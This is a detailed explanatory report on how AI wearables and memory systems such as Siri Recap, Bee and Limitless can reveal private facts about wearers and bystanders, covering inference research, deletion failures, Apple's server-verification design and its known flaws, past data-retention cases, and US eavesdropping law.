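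Kaneko and colleagues compared assistants with and without memory. When the assistant could consult its notes during a conversation, later summaries revealed more about people, because it brought up what it believed about them and they confirmed it. In a pilot, the researchers asked eight human participants not to state any of the attributes being inferred, and the software still worked out more about every one of them with memory switched on. Siri Recap only listens, so it can't prompt anyone in this way, but Friend's pendant talks back. The study didn't compare summaries with transcripts, so it doesn't show how much personal information summarising removes.

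Summaries can also repeat what someone wanted kept quiet. In *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2023), models that summarised a meeting for everyone present often included a secret from the start of the meeting that one attendee was not supposed to know. Those models are now three years old, and newer ones may leak less. *CanaryBench* (2026) warns that summaries of whole groups of chatbot conversations can also leak names and other identifying text, especially when they quote the conversations.

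Software that uses the notes can also reveal sensitive facts without stating them. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gave five AI assistants short notes about a person, three of which pointed to something sensitive such as diabetes, a pregnancy or money trouble. The assistants then answered routine messages about hotels, meals and travel, and a separate model tried to guess the sensitive fact from the replies alone. When told to protect privacy, three of the assistants named the fact in less than 1 percent of cases, but the separate model still guessed it in 16 to 25 percent, with three guesses per reply and five replies per case. A request for a hotel fridge and a low-sugar breakfast, for example, suggests diabetes. Bee can draft emails from what it hears, so a summary the wearer never shows anyone could still influence a message to a colleague.

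A product with searchable notes may also store a list of numbers for each note, which it uses to find notes with similar meanings. Liu and colleagues studied a model that computes such lists while summarising hospital records. Simple classifiers could recover a patient's recorded race from the lists, although the model had not received the race field. When the researchers retrained the model to hide race in one type of list, the classifiers' accuracy on that type fell close to chance, but another type still revealed much more. A maker that lets wearers delete a note would need to delete these numbers along with the text.

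## What weeks of text reveal when combined

A single note may reveal little about anyone, but software that keeps months of notes can compare them. Several conversations together may reveal a habit or secret that nobody mentioned in any of them.

### How notes become a profile

*Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes the loop that most software uses to give a language model long-term memory. When new text arrives, the software searches its store for related items and passes them to the model along with the text. The model then writes new items, such as a fact ("Alice moved to Lyon"), a correction to an older fact, or a summary. The software stores these for later searches, so the model eventually writes notes based on its own notes. In one test run, it wrote 967 items from 2,795 turns of conversation.

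A stored fact may remain after a new one contradicts it. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that sells a memory service for AI software, keeps the old version and shows the latest one in search results. A friend's former partner or previous job could stay on file.

Some systems also look for patterns in what they record. *LightMem-Ego* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype for phones and smart glasses that cuts video and sound into short events, combines these into a lasting record of episodes, and derives routines, preferences and relationships from them. The wearer can ask what they usually do after arriving at the office. In a test with 27 questions about 46 minutes of video, human judges accepted seven of nine answers that summarised what had happened, but only three of nine about what somebody had said. The test is tiny, but it suggests that such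 software may be able to summarise events before it can reliably recall what people said.

Amazon's Bee already does much of this for paying customers. It extracts "facts" about the wearer's preferences, relationships, work and commitments from the transcripts, according to Bee (2026), which calls the data "extremely sensitive" in its instructions for outside AI assistants. Each fact is a separate entry that the wearer can confirm, edit or search for.

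Bee's daily summary can combine an overview of the day's conversations with summaries of the wearer's email and calendar and a list of places visited, including street addresses and map coordinates. Another command, described in Bee's developer guide, groups places by how often the wearer goes there, which would pick out home and work for most people. The Pro subscription, at $11.99 a month, includes unlimited storage and links to email, calendar, photos, health data and Amazon shopping. The free plan stores 14 days of data.

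The front page of Bee's developer documentation, *Your AI, your memory*, suggests that wearers ask, "Who is John and how do I know him?" To answer, the software has to gather what the wearer's conversations contain about John. John may have talked to the wearer five times over a year without ever hearing of Bee.

### Daily Insights

Bee's Daily Insights feature is the clearest example of a product built on this accumulated text. It shows trends in feelings and relationships, and according to Amazon it also picks out themes that recur across weeks and recommends personal goals. Amazon says that over months Bee can show, for example, how the wearer tends to respond under stress, or which commitments they make on Mondays and drop by Friday. Customers have started asking Bee how to become better communicators.

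The software has to infer each of these examples because the wearer never stated it. It can only find a broken commitment by comparing Monday's conversation with what happened later in the week, and it needs many days of conversations to find a trend in the wearer's feelings. These inferences are the purpose of the feature, and many wearers may find them valuable. But if Bee detects that the wearer and their sister have been talking less and arguing more, it has also created a record about the sister, who doesn't receive the insights.

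Amazon has not published figures on how often Daily Insights is right. The best evidence on what such software can learn comes from a similar system that a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built and tested.

### Predicting what somebody will do next

In *Before You Say It* (2026), Samaradivakara, Danry and colleagues paid 14 people $100 each to wear a smartwatch for 7 to 10 days of ordinary life. The watch detected speech and sent clips of two to three minutes to a server, where software transcribed them, separated the speakers, and recognised the participant's voice from a 20-second sample. The software replaced names of people and organisations with placeholders and deleted the audio immediately. The transcripts stayed on the device, encrypted. Participants had to tell people around them about the recording and get their consent before each interaction.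 They could remove anything from the transcripts before the analysis, and they removed 0.16 percent.

The researchers' total of over 1,000 hours is probably listening time rather than talking time. The transcripts held 15,066 utterances averaging 49 words, or about 82 hours of speech at 150 words a minute. That is around six hours per participant, including what other people said.

A language model used these transcripts to write rules of the form IF, THEN, EXCEPT. The IF part describes a situation, such as the time, the place, the other person's role and the participant's mood. The THEN part describes how the participant tends to respond, and the EXCEPT part describes when the habit doesn't apply. One rule might be that IF a person in authority challenges the participant, THEN the participant deflects, EXCEPT when the challenger is of equal standing.

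The software counted the examples for and against each rule and merged overlapping rules. A rule with five examples for it and three against would score 5 / (5 + 3), or about 0.63, which the software labelled "often". During a later conversation, it applied a rule only if every IF condition was present and no exceptions were.

The task was to predict the kind of reply the participant would give next, such as agreeing, asking a question or revealing a feeling, not its exact wording. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made the predictions, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored them from 0 to 1 for how well they matched the real reply. Separately, 40 human raters ranked four of the methods on 200 cases.

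| What the model had besides the current conversation | Average score | Average score on habits participants wanted to change | Ranked first by human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.463 | 0.607 | 18% |
| The participant's full history | 0.502 | 0.619 | 24% |
| A free-form summary of the participant's habits | – | – | 15% |
| Another participant's rules | 0.460 | – | – |
| The participant's own rules | 0.597 | 0.858 | 43% |

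The judge gave partial credit, so a score of 0.597 does not mean that 59.7 percent of predictions were right. The differences between rows are more informative. Another participant's rules were no more useful than having no history, so the gain from a person's own rules came from something particular to that person. That gain grew as the software collected more conversations, while predictions made from the full history barely improved.

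One participant had a habit of holding back ideas from a supervisor. When the supervisor asked if anything was "jumping out" at them, the model without any history predicted that the participant would share an idea. The model with the rules predicted that the participant would go along with the plan and contribute nothing, which is what happened.

The 0.858 figure covers only predictions at the 912 moments when the software judged that one of 114 rules applied. Participants had reviewed a selection of their rules and flagged these as habits they wanted to change. The method was therefore tested where it was most confident, on rules the participants had already recognised as true. Still, if a device can best predict the behaviour people are least happy with, those are the predictions they would least want a stranger to have.

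The study included only 14 people, all fluent English speakers willing to wear a recorder, so it is too small to show how well this would work for everybody. For one participant, the rules made the predictions worse. Scoring by a language model is another weakness, though the human rankings agreed closely with GPT-5's. Both models are now dated, and newer ones would probably make better predictions from the same text.

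However, raters ranked the free-form summary first less often than the method with no history. All the methods with a history started from the same conversations, so the form in which software keeps them matters a great deal. A maker that held only loose prose about its customers would find it harder to predict what they do. This is mildly reassuring about Siri Recap, which keeps short summaries, although the summary in the study described a person's general habits and the researchers did not try to derive rules from notes on single conversations. It is less reassuring about Bee, because anyone with the transcripts can write the rules later.

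The study also shows that masking names does little to protect a bystander who is close to the wearer. One participant wanted to be more patient with their mother, who kept repeating herself, but would ask her why. The description of this habit contains no names but mentions the mother's "cognitive repetition", so anyone who knows the participant can identify her and guess that she may have memory problems.

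An earlier study by the same group, *Mind Mapper* (Danry, Billa and colleagues, 2026), collected over 700 hours from 12 people and asked them what they thought of such rules. According to its MIT Media Lab project page, 15 people had started, and the participants rated 86 percent of the patterns as accurate, compared with 76 percent for a simpler method. General descriptions of character seem accurate to most people, so the more convincing result is that participants picked out their own patterns from other people's 81 percent of the time.

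One pattern was a tendency to buy immediately when an offer was for a limited time. Knowing this could help a friend talk the wearer out of a purchase or help a shop time an offer. The researchers warn that detailed models of behaviour could enable manipulation, and they favour keeping the data on the wearer's own device. Participants still seemed to value the patterns. Nearly half said that seeing the patterns made them want to change, and in follow-up interviews for the later study, one participant preferred a reminder from a watch to one from a person because it would be "less judgmental".

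### A pregnancy in five summaries

Combining notes can also reveal a single fact that somebody is keeping quiet. In an invented example, Ruth wears a listening device at work, and over five weeks it summarises five conversations that mention her colleague Nina.

| Week | What the summary contains | An ordinary explanation | How many times likelier if Nina is pregnant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At the team lunch, Nina swapped the sushi for a cooked dish | She dislikes raw fish | 4 |
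| 2 | At drinks after work, Nina had tonic water | She was driving | 5 |
| 3 | Nina will miss Thursday's meeting for an appointment | The dentist | 2 |
| 4 | Nina suggested that Omar speak at the autumn conference in her place | Omar deserves a turn | 5 |
| 5 | Nina asked Ruth what it is like to live further out, in a house | She is tired of her flat | 2 |

If 3 in 100 women in Nina's position are pregnant at any time, the odds before any of the clues are 3 to 97. Each clue multiplies the odds by the number in the last column:

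3/97 × 4 × 5 × 2 × 5 × 2 ≈ 12.4

Odds of 12.4 to 1 are a probability of about 93 percent. The strongest clue alone would have raised the probability from 3 percent to only 13 percent. The multiplication treats the clues as independent, but a woman who was simply trying to eat and drink more healthily might produce two of them at once, so the true probability would be lower than 93 percent, though still high enough to start a rumour.

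Observant colleagues do work this out unaided, but they have to be present each time and remember a glass of tonic water three weeks later. Ruth's device might have picked up the drinks order from the next table, as Cox's watch did with the café customers. Even if Ruth isn't curious about Nina, a feature that looks for themes across weeks could suggest that Ruth congratulate her.

Combining the summaries this way requires keeping all five. If Ruth used Siri Recap and set it to delete unsaved summaries after seven days, her phone would never hold more than two of the five. Short retention therefore protects against this kind of inference, but the wearer decides whether to use it.

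Linked data can expose the wearer in the same way. Say Ruth is looking for a new job. Her calendar shows "dentist" on Tuesday at ten, her location record shows her at a rival firm's address then, and her email summary mentions that a former manager has agreed to be a referee. Each of these might pass unnoticed on its own, but Bee's daily summary is designed to put calendar, location and email on one page, where anyone who borrowed her unlocked phone could see them together.

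Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, tested how well a language model can infer secrets from scattered evidence. They invented 456 secrets and spread the evidence for each through simulated conversations spanning one to three months. No single message gave any secret away. Discovering that a company had hired a firm owned by its finance chief's wife, for example, required connecting a contract, a company filing, a dinner and a staff list. When the model received all the evidence for a secret, it chose the right answer from four options 96 to 99 percent of the time.

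The researchers designed these trails to be solvable, gave the model the relevant messages and told it what to look for. Someone browsing a stolen archive would have none of that help. The study also can't show how often real conversations contain such trails, but it makes a strong case that checking each note separately for sensitive content, as Apple's filters do, will miss some of what the notes reveal together.

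### Deleting one conversation

Suppose Nina finds out about the device and asks Ruth to delete the lunch conversation, and Ruth does. If the software has already saved a fact such as "Nina avoids raw fish", that fact may remain, along with any weekly summary or conclusion that drew on it.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems with lasting memory, found that deletion is one of the least developed parts of the field. Many systems only make old records harder to find. Others delete the item the user can see but keep the summaries made from it. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a claim in a profile can stay active after the conversation it came from is gone.

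Deleting a memory can create another copy of its text. *Forget the Lineage* examines the code of mem0, a widely used memory tool, and reports that the tool writes the text of a deleted memory into a history table. Backups and unused parts of a database file can hold further copies.

Bee's help guide, *Just speak naturally, no special commands needed*, describes deleting a summary and deleting a fact as separate actions on different screens, so a wearer who wants to remove a remark should probably check both. According to Bee's developer guide, notes exported to a computer stay there after the wearer deletes the originals, until they run a full export into a new folder. Bee's delete button also can't remove anything an outside assistant has already read from Bee.

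Reliable deletion would require the software to record, whenever it writes something, which earlier items it used. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) defines deleting a piece of information as removing the matching text and everything derived from it. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) tested this idea with a complete record of which items were derived from which. Deleting only the original could leave the information recoverable from a derived copy, but deleting the derived copies too prevented recovery by that route. Real systems seldom have such complete records, because when a model reads 20 old notes and writes a new one, nothing shows which of them influenced it. The cautious course is to treat all 20 as sources.

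A mature profile may draw on hundreds of conversations, so deleting everything connected with one of them, though cautious, could erase most of the profile. *Stashbird* (2026) proposes a compromise. Its software lists the conversations that support each stored fact. When the user deletes a conversation, the software takes it off every list and removes the facts left with no support. It also withdraws any affected summary until a model has rewritten it.

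This works well for a fact that several conversations state outright, such as where somebody lives. It works less well for a conclusion drawn from several clues together. If the software had inferred Nina's pregnancy from five conversations, deleting one would leave four on the list, and the conclusion would stay. Rewriting a summary also requires the remaining source text, so a product that deletes its transcripts would have to rewrite the summary from other summaries or drop it.

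Even perfect tracking leaves the other clues in place. In the invented example, deleting the record of the tonic water lowers the probability only from 93 to about 71 percent, and software could draw the same conclusion again the following week. Zhang and colleagues measured this effect in simulated conversations that also stated each secret outright at some point. After they deleted that statement and everything derived from it, the model could still recover 85 to 99 percent of the secrets from the remaining evidence. After they deleted ten more messages per secret, chosen by a language model, 39 to 76 percent of the secrets were still recoverable.

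About three well-chosen deletions per secret would have been enough on average. The software failed because it searched for messages resembling the deletion request, which found only about half of the evidence. A request to forget Nina's pregnancy would turn up messages about babies and doctors long before one about who should speak at a conference.

The results also show that a wearer can't check a deletion by asking the assistant, because its search can miss evidence that is still stored. In the system that searched whole conversations at a time, the assistant's search led to the right answer for only 4 to 11 percent of the secrets after the extra deletions. When the researchers gave the same model the surviving evidence directly, it recovered 54 to 64 percent. Ruth could ask her device whether Nina was pregnant, get no answer, and tell Nina in good faith that everything was gone.

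## When deletion can be checked, and when promises about deletion have failed

Ruth could not tell whether her own device still held evidence of Nina's pregnancy, and checking a company's servers would be harder still. A deleted file leaves nothing to inspect, so anyone who believes a deletion promise has to rely on something other than the file itself.

The assurance customers get about deletion is most often a written policy. The company states what it does with the audio, and customers trust the honesty and competence of the company and any later owner. Regulators can punish a company that breaks its word, but the punishment tends to come years later. Amazon's post about Bee offers customers little beyond a policy.

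A design that keeps the audio out of the company's reach, as Apple says the Secure Exclave does, is a better reason for trust than a promise to delete it. Customers still have to believe that Apple built what it described and won't change it in an update. Outsiders can settle some of that doubt by examining the software and publishing what they find.

Apple has done most to invite inspection of Private Cloud Compute, the servers that write Siri Recap's summaries. These servers receive shortened text and never audio, so inspecting them can verify what happens to the text but not the claim about the audio, which depends on the watch and the phone.

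### How outsiders can check Apple's servers

The server has to decrypt each request before a language model can summarise the text. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's technical overview, explains why ordinary cloud services are hard to trust once the data is decrypted. A new software version might start logging customers' data by accident, or an engineer might copy data from a live server during an outage, and nobody outside the company would know.

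As a first defence, Apple's servers delete the data in a request once they have answered it, and they regularly recycle the memory that handled it. A security processor encrypts each server's storage with new random keys at every restart and does not save the old ones, so any data left from before the restart is unreadable. Engineers cannot log in remotely, and log entries can leave the machine only if they are of a kind Apple has specified in advance.

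Apple then publishes a measurement of the servers' code, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code, in a public log from which nobody can remove an entry undetected. It releases the software itself within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if the relevant updates are out. Phones may therefore send text for up to 90 days to software that researchers have not yet seen, but Apple cannot later show them a different version.

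Each server proves with its hardware keys which software it is running, and the phone encrypts the request so that only servers running software listed in the log can open it. If Apple installed a program that saved every request, it would have to list that program in the log, where researchers could eventually study it. Otherwise, phones would not send requests to the servers running it. A relay run by another company also hides the phone's internet address, which makes it harder to single out one person's requests.

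In *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, Apple releases source code for some components and offers rewards to anyone who finds a serious flaw. Researchers can also run a nearly identical copy of the server software on a Mac.

Apple says wearers can turn on a report in the iPhone's privacy settings and export a file showing the requests that Private Cloud Compute processed, including those from the watch. The file shows what left the phone, but not what the server did with it. Apple may also collect a request's approximate size, the feature that sent it and how long it took, though it says it cannot link these details to an account.

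### What researchers have found

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and confirmed that it follows the published protocol. Between December 2025 and early March 2026, they also tested the servers with a chat program they had built, which sent each question without any earlier messages. The replies did not depend on previous requests, as one would expect if the servers kept nothing. This is fairly weak evidence, because a server could store requests without using them in a reply.

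No cryptographic method can force a server to delete data, so deletion depends on the software, as Dittmar and colleagues point out. Inspectors must read most of that software in compiled form, without the labels that help people follow it. Compiling Apple's published source code also doesn't produce an identical program, so inspectors can't use that method to prove that the code matches the software.

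The running servers differ from their source code in at least one place. The code checks the signature on a token that shows a device may use the service, but the servers accepted tokens with the signature blanked out. Tokens meant for a single use worked for between two and five requests. Another weakness could let someone link requests from the same device, although only the server handling a request receives everything needed to do so. None of these findings suggests that a server kept anyone's text. But the running system can differ from its documentation, and the researchers needed experiments to find the differences.

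Help Net Security's *Apple Intelligence flaw kept stolen tokens reusable on another device* reports a related problem, which Apple has made harder to exploit but not fully fixed. A thief could use the stolen tokens to exhaust the victim's allowance, which the victim would probably mistake for a service interruption. This would not expose the victim's summaries.

A flaw in the servers themselves was more serious. Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* describes how Drinor, a researcher at Sentry Security, attacked the first program that runs when a server starts. The program unpacked archives without properly checking the file names inside, so a doctored archive could put files where they did not belong. Drinor planted a settings file that made the server's logging program send its output to an outside address. In tests, that output included which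 app made each request, the length of the text and the response times, but the article does not report that it included the text itself. For Siri Recap, such data might reveal that somebody's watch had summarised a long conversation.

The planted file was not part of the software that the server measures, so a tampered server would have passed the check that every phone makes before sending text. Drinor worked only on Apple's simulated server, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the official record of the flaw, states that an attacker would have needed a "privileged network position". Apple fixed the flaw and paid Drinor $150,000. Inspection worked in this case, since an outsider found the flaw with tools that Apple had provided.

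Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, raise the more basic objection that a measurement identifies a program without showing how it behaves. They built two small servers that processed photographs and put both on an approved list. The servers returned identical finished pictures, but one kept nothing and the other kept a gradient, a set of numbers that a neural network would use to learn from the image. Both passed every check on 27 photographs. The researchers could use the gradient, about 48 KB in size, to reconstruct almost perfectly the small version of the photograph that the network had processed.

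The experiment imitated Apple's checks on ordinary computers, and Husain and Nguyen do not claim that Apple learns from customers' data. It also left out the people who read the published software, who might well notice a program computing gradients it doesn't need. Still, the experiment shows that the wording of most deletion promises lets a server delete its input and keep something computed from it, as Amazon's Halo band did openly with moods. Apple's broader promise rules out keeping user data "in any form" after the response, and inspectors would need to test that whole promise.

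### Google's servers

Apple built Private Cloud Compute on its own chips in its own data centres. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some new work would run on Google Cloud, using Nvidia and Intel processors and a Google security chip. Apple wants this capacity for its most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and software agents that use tools. According to InfoQ (2026), Apple's own servers are still running alongside Google's, and the companies have not disclosed which Google regions are involved.

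Apple still decides which software its devices will trust, and it promises to publish the Google-hosted software too. It also keeps a tamper-evident register of the hardware. Where a compromised component could leak data, proof of what software is running must come from security hardware made by at least two independent suppliers, so breaking one supplier's chip should not be enough to fake that proof.

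But Husain and Nguyen note that users must now trust more vendors and supply chains. The protection also depends on confidential computing, in which processors shield a running program from the machine's owner. Unmitigated Risk (2026), a security blog whose author supports the technique, describes a record of vulnerabilities that grows every year. It also calls Apple's public log an advance on earlier systems.

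Apple also wrote that the protections would arrive gradually during a summer preview, so the Google servers went into use before all the protections were in place. In the same week, Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), both of Google, wrote that the platform already "meets the rigorous security, confidentiality, and transparency goals" that Apple had set. Apple's account is more cautious and safer to rely on. Apple promised an updated security guide later in the year.

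The move may not affect Siri Recap, because summarising a chat is probably not demanding enough to need Google's servers. Apple also describes the watch features as working within its own hardware and software architecture, but it does not name the data centre, and wearers cannot choose one.

### What inspection cannot reach

Even if inspectors proved that Apple's servers keep nothing, the finished summary would still be on the wearer's devices, and a log of server software would not list any copies exported to Notes or emailed to a colleague.

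Inspectors can find out whether a program deletes a transcript, but not whether the wearer has already photographed it on the screen. An audit of Apple therefore does very little for a bystander who worries mainly about the wearer.

### Alexa transcripts that outlived deletion requests

The clearest failure of a written promise concerns Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Amazon had repeatedly assured customers that they could delete their voice recordings. In May 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced a case against Amazon over its handling of children's data. According to the complaint, which the Justice Department filed for the FTC, Alexa's default settings kept recordings and transcripts indefinitely, even if a customer had stopped using the account months or years before.

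When parents asked Amazon to delete what their children had said, the company deleted the transcripts from some databases but kept them in others, where it could still use them, according to the FTC's guidance to businesses. The FTC also argued that Amazon had a commercial reason to keep children's speech, because children talk differently from adults and the recordings were valuable for teaching Alexa to understand them.

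Amazon replied that parents could easily delete individual recordings and transcripts, and could choose not to save recordings at all. The company settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The Justice Department announced that Amazon had agreed to a court order and a $25 million civil penalty. The order barred Amazon from creating or improving any "data product" with voice data that customers had asked it to delete. The FTC and the Justice Department defined that term to include data inferred from voice information, so the ban also covered derived records.

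The Alexa case is a close parallel to wearables because the transcripts survived after customers thought they had deleted them. Amazon bought Bee two years after that case and now promises that it cannot open Bee's transcripts. If that promise is true, Amazon cannot train its products on them as it did with Alexa's, but customers have only Amazon's word for it.

### Deleted chats under a court order

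A court can also force a company to keep data against its wishes. The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and on 13 May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days, but the order required it to keep them, including "temporary" chats, for most free and paid consumer accounts, even though the users had no part in the lawsuit.

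OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, and the company returned to its usual deletion schedule. However, it kept some of the data it had preserved between April and September, so a person who deleted a chat that June could not count on it being erased within 30 days.

A court could order any wearable maker that can read the text on its servers to stop deleting it. A maker that never receives the audio has none to preserve. A court might in theory order such a maker to redesign its product, but that would be far more unusual, and in Apple's case any change to the server software would appear in the public log.

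### An Echo setting that Amazon withdrew

Until 28 March 2025, owners of a few Echo models in the United States could choose a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings". The speaker turned each request into text itself and sent Amazon only the text. Amazon withdrew the setting, saying that its new generative AI features needed the cloud's processing power. It moved these customers to "Don't Save Recordings", a setting that sends the audio to Amazon, which promises to delete it after processing.

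Amazon told customers in advance and broke no promise, and very few people had used the setting that kept their audio at home. Still, a software change was enough to replace that design with a policy about what Amazon would do with the audio. The maker of any wearable that receives updates could do the same. Someone who buys a device because it handles audio locally has no assurance that it will still do so in three years, unless the maker has made an enforceable commitment to that.

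### A new owner for Limitless

Meta bought Limitless on 5 December 2025. Limitless stopped selling its pendant, promised existing customers at least another year of support, and asked them to accept new terms and a new privacy policy. It withdrew the service in some places, including the European Union and the United Kingdom. Customers could export their data or delete it.

These were reasonable choices for the wearers, who at least learned of the sale. The other people they recorded had no account and received no email. A friend who agreed to speak near a startup's pendant in 2024 had not agreed to let the company that runs Facebook hold the recording.

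Limitless had let its customers keep audio, so Meta could acquire recordings of their voices when it bought the company. If Limitless had deleted the audio, Meta could have acquired only the text and any voiceprints. A sale can therefore undo a policy without anyone breaking it. Bee's customers also went through a sale, when Amazon bought that company.

### Doorbell footage that seemed not to exist

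Nancy Guthrie, the 84-year-old mother of the television presenter Savannah Guthrie, disappeared from her home near Tucson, Arizona, on 1 February 2026. Somebody had disconnected her Google Nest doorbell camera during the night. She had no subscription to store its video, and the county sheriff initially said no footage was available. Nine days after she disappeared, the FBI released pictures of a masked, armed person at her door. FBI director Kash Patel said investigators and private companies had recovered the video from residual data in backend systems.

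Few people would object to the result, but the footage still existed when neither the family nor the local police could get it. Storage systems often mark data as free to overwrite but don't overwrite it until later, and a customer who sees an empty history in an app can't tell whether that has happened. Google had not promised to erase unsaved video immediately, so the problem was mainly a mistaken assumption, which the sheriff shared, rather than a broken promise.

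For wearables, it matters most whether sound reaches a server. Nest cameras send their video to Google, so there was video to recover. Siri Recap sends only text, and Apple's random storage keys should make any data left on its servers unreadable after a restart. A wearable that sends audio to a server for transcription would be more like the Nest cameras.

### Does nothing exist to hand over?

Apple says there is no recording to "produce if requested by any party, because no recording exists". The cases above show why this is valuable. If the watch works as described, a judge cannot order Apple to preserve the audio, and the FBI cannot recover it from a server that never had it. Apple says it cannot read properly encrypted summaries either, so demanding those from Apple should also fail.

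The demand can go to the wearer instead. Under the US federal rules for civil lawsuits, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents and electronic records, and can subpoena people outside the case. In a criminal investigation, police with a warrant can search a phone. Both procedures are available whether or not anyone made a sound recording.

Suppose Nina, from the invented example, loses a promotion and sues her employer for pregnancy discrimination. Much would depend on who knew she was pregnant, and when. Both sides would have reason to subpoena Ruth, whose phone might hold summaries of the lunch, the drinks and the talk about the conference. The lawyers would get Ruth's notes of what Nina said and did, and Nina might learn only then that the notes existed. If Ruth had copied one into a work email, the employer would already have it.

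Automatic deletion would help only if it had run in time. A person who expects to be part of a lawsuit generally has to stop destroying relevant records, which includes switching off a seven-day deletion timer. Deleting the summaries after the subpoena arrived could put Ruth in serious trouble. If she had turned on the iPhone's privacy report, which can be used to check Apple's promise, it would have created another record, and the exported file could show that her watch had been sending requests.

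The lawyers could ask for a word-for-word transcript if Ruth used Bee, or for any snippet she had saved if she used Live Rewind. A judge might give an error-prone summary little weight or exclude it, but the lawyers could still use it to decide whom to question.

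## What recording and data protection law says when no recording is kept

Making Ruth's summaries may have been illegal, whatever a court later did with them. The main American eavesdropping statutes forbid using a device to listen in, not only to record, so Apple's answer that its features create no recording does not settle the matter.

### What the American statutes forbid

The federal Wiretap Act makes it a crime to intentionally intercept a spoken conversation. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* define interception as the "aural or other acquisition" of a communication's contents with a device, and contents as any information about its "substance, purport, or meaning". Neither definition mentions storage. A summary of someone's holiday plans is information about the substance of a conversation, so a watch that produces one has probably acquired the contents, even if it deletes the audio seconds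 later.

The U.S. Department of Justice's archived guidance, *Definition—"Intercept"*, limits interception to acquiring a communication as it happens. Live Rewind shows the words up to 15 seconds late, but the microphone picks them up as people speak, so the delay probably doesn't matter under this definition.

Sound that the buffer overwrites before anyone asks for the text is a harder case. No person or program learns any words from it, which is the best legal argument for deleting quickly, but Siri Recap's detector still registers that people are talking. Until Congress changed the definition in 1986, federal law counted a conversation's existence and the identity of the people in it as "contents". New Hampshire's definition still includes both.

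The U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023) exempts a private person from the federal ban on intercepting conversations if they are a party to the conversation or if one party has agreed beforehand. The exemption doesn't apply if the purpose is to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong). Anyone who violates the ban faces up to five years in prison.

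Several states require the consent of everyone in a conversation. The California Penal Code's *Section 632* (2024) makes it a crime to use an "electronic amplifying or recording device" to eavesdrop on or record a confidential conversation without that consent. A maker could argue that a watch that stores nothing is neither kind of device. But eavesdropping and recording are separate offences under the section, and even a short buffer is a recording of a sort.

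A conversation isn't confidential in California if the people in it could reasonably expect someone to overhear or record them. It can be confidential even if its subject isn't secret. In August 2025, a federal judge refused to dismiss a claim, partly under section 632, about an AI agent that handled a call to Domino's Pizza, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

In Illinois, an eavesdropping device is any device capable of hearing or recording a spoken conversation, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Definitions*. Under its *Elements of the offense; affirmative defense*, an outsider may not secretly use one to overhear, transmit or record a private conversation. A party to the conversation may not secretly use one to transmit or record it without the others' consent, but the rule for parties does not cover overhearing.

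Ruth could therefore argue that turning Nina's words into text is not recording them in Illinois, because the legislature named transcribing in its rule on private electronic communications and left it out of the rules on speech. The weak point in her argument is transmission, because the watch sends sound to the phone and the phone sends condensed text to Apple. Whether sending sound between one's own devices counts as transmission is an open question.

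New Hampshire's wording is the least favourable to Apple. The New Hampshire General Court's *Wiretapping and Eavesdropping* defines interception as the acquisition of a conversation's contents "or the recording of" them, so proving that no recording exists does not rule out interception.

All four laws make some allowance for hearing aids. The federal and New Hampshire exemptions cover devices that correct poor hearing to "not better than normal". A wearer with hearing loss who uses Live Rewind to catch a waiter's words has a fair claim to that exemption. The exemption would be hard to apply to a summary of a conversation the wearer never tried to hear.

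### Three conversations

Suppose Ruth's watch summarises her own conversation with Nina. Ruth is a party to the conversation, so federal law lets her capture it without telling Nina. In New Hampshire, the same act could be a misdemeanor. In California, it would depend on whether Nina could reasonably expect that no one was overhearing or recording them. That expectation may be reasonable in an office with the door closed but not in a crowded canteen.

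If the watch summarises a conversation between two strangers at the next table, Ruth's consent doesn't count because she isn't a party to the conversation, and neither stranger has consented. So the one-party rule doesn't help her, even under federal law, and in New Hampshire the offence becomes a felony if she acted wilfully.

Ruth's best defence is that people in a café can't expect privacy. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *New Hampshire* guide says journalists need no consent to record people in public where there is no reasonable expectation of privacy. But people can sometimes have that expectation in a public place. In *Kee v. City of Rowlett* (2001), which concerned a police microphone at a graveside, a federal appeals court listed factors to weigh, including how loudly people spoke, how near others were and whether it took technology to hear them. Two people talking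 loudly at the next table would have a weak claim to privacy, but two murmuring in a corner would have a better one, especially if the microphone caught words that Ruth couldn't hear.

The third conversation is a phone call that the watch picks up through a wall, as Cox's watch did. Living with the caller doesn't make the wearer a party to the call. Someone who has gone into another room and shut the door has a much stronger expectation of privacy than a café customer. That expectation would be weaker if the wearer could make out every word without the watch.

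| | Federal law | California | Illinois | New Hampshire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wearer's own conversation | Lawful without the other person's consent, unless the purpose is a crime or tort | Needs everyone's consent if the talk is confidential | Needs everyone's consent if the talk is private and the wearer secretly records or transmits it | Needs everyone's consent if the speaker reasonably expects no interception; otherwise a misdemeanor |
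| Strangers at the next table | A crime if they were justified in expecting no interception | A crime if the talk is confidential | A crime to overhear them secretly with a device if the talk is private | A felony if they reasonably expected no interception |
| A call through a wall | Same test, easier for the caller to meet | Same test, easier to meet | Same test, easier to meet | Same test, easier to meet |

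Every offence in the table also requires some form of intent. A wearer who did not know that Siri Recap would summarise a conversation at a neighbouring table could say it was an accident. That would be difficult to argue after reading several such summaries and leaving the feature on.

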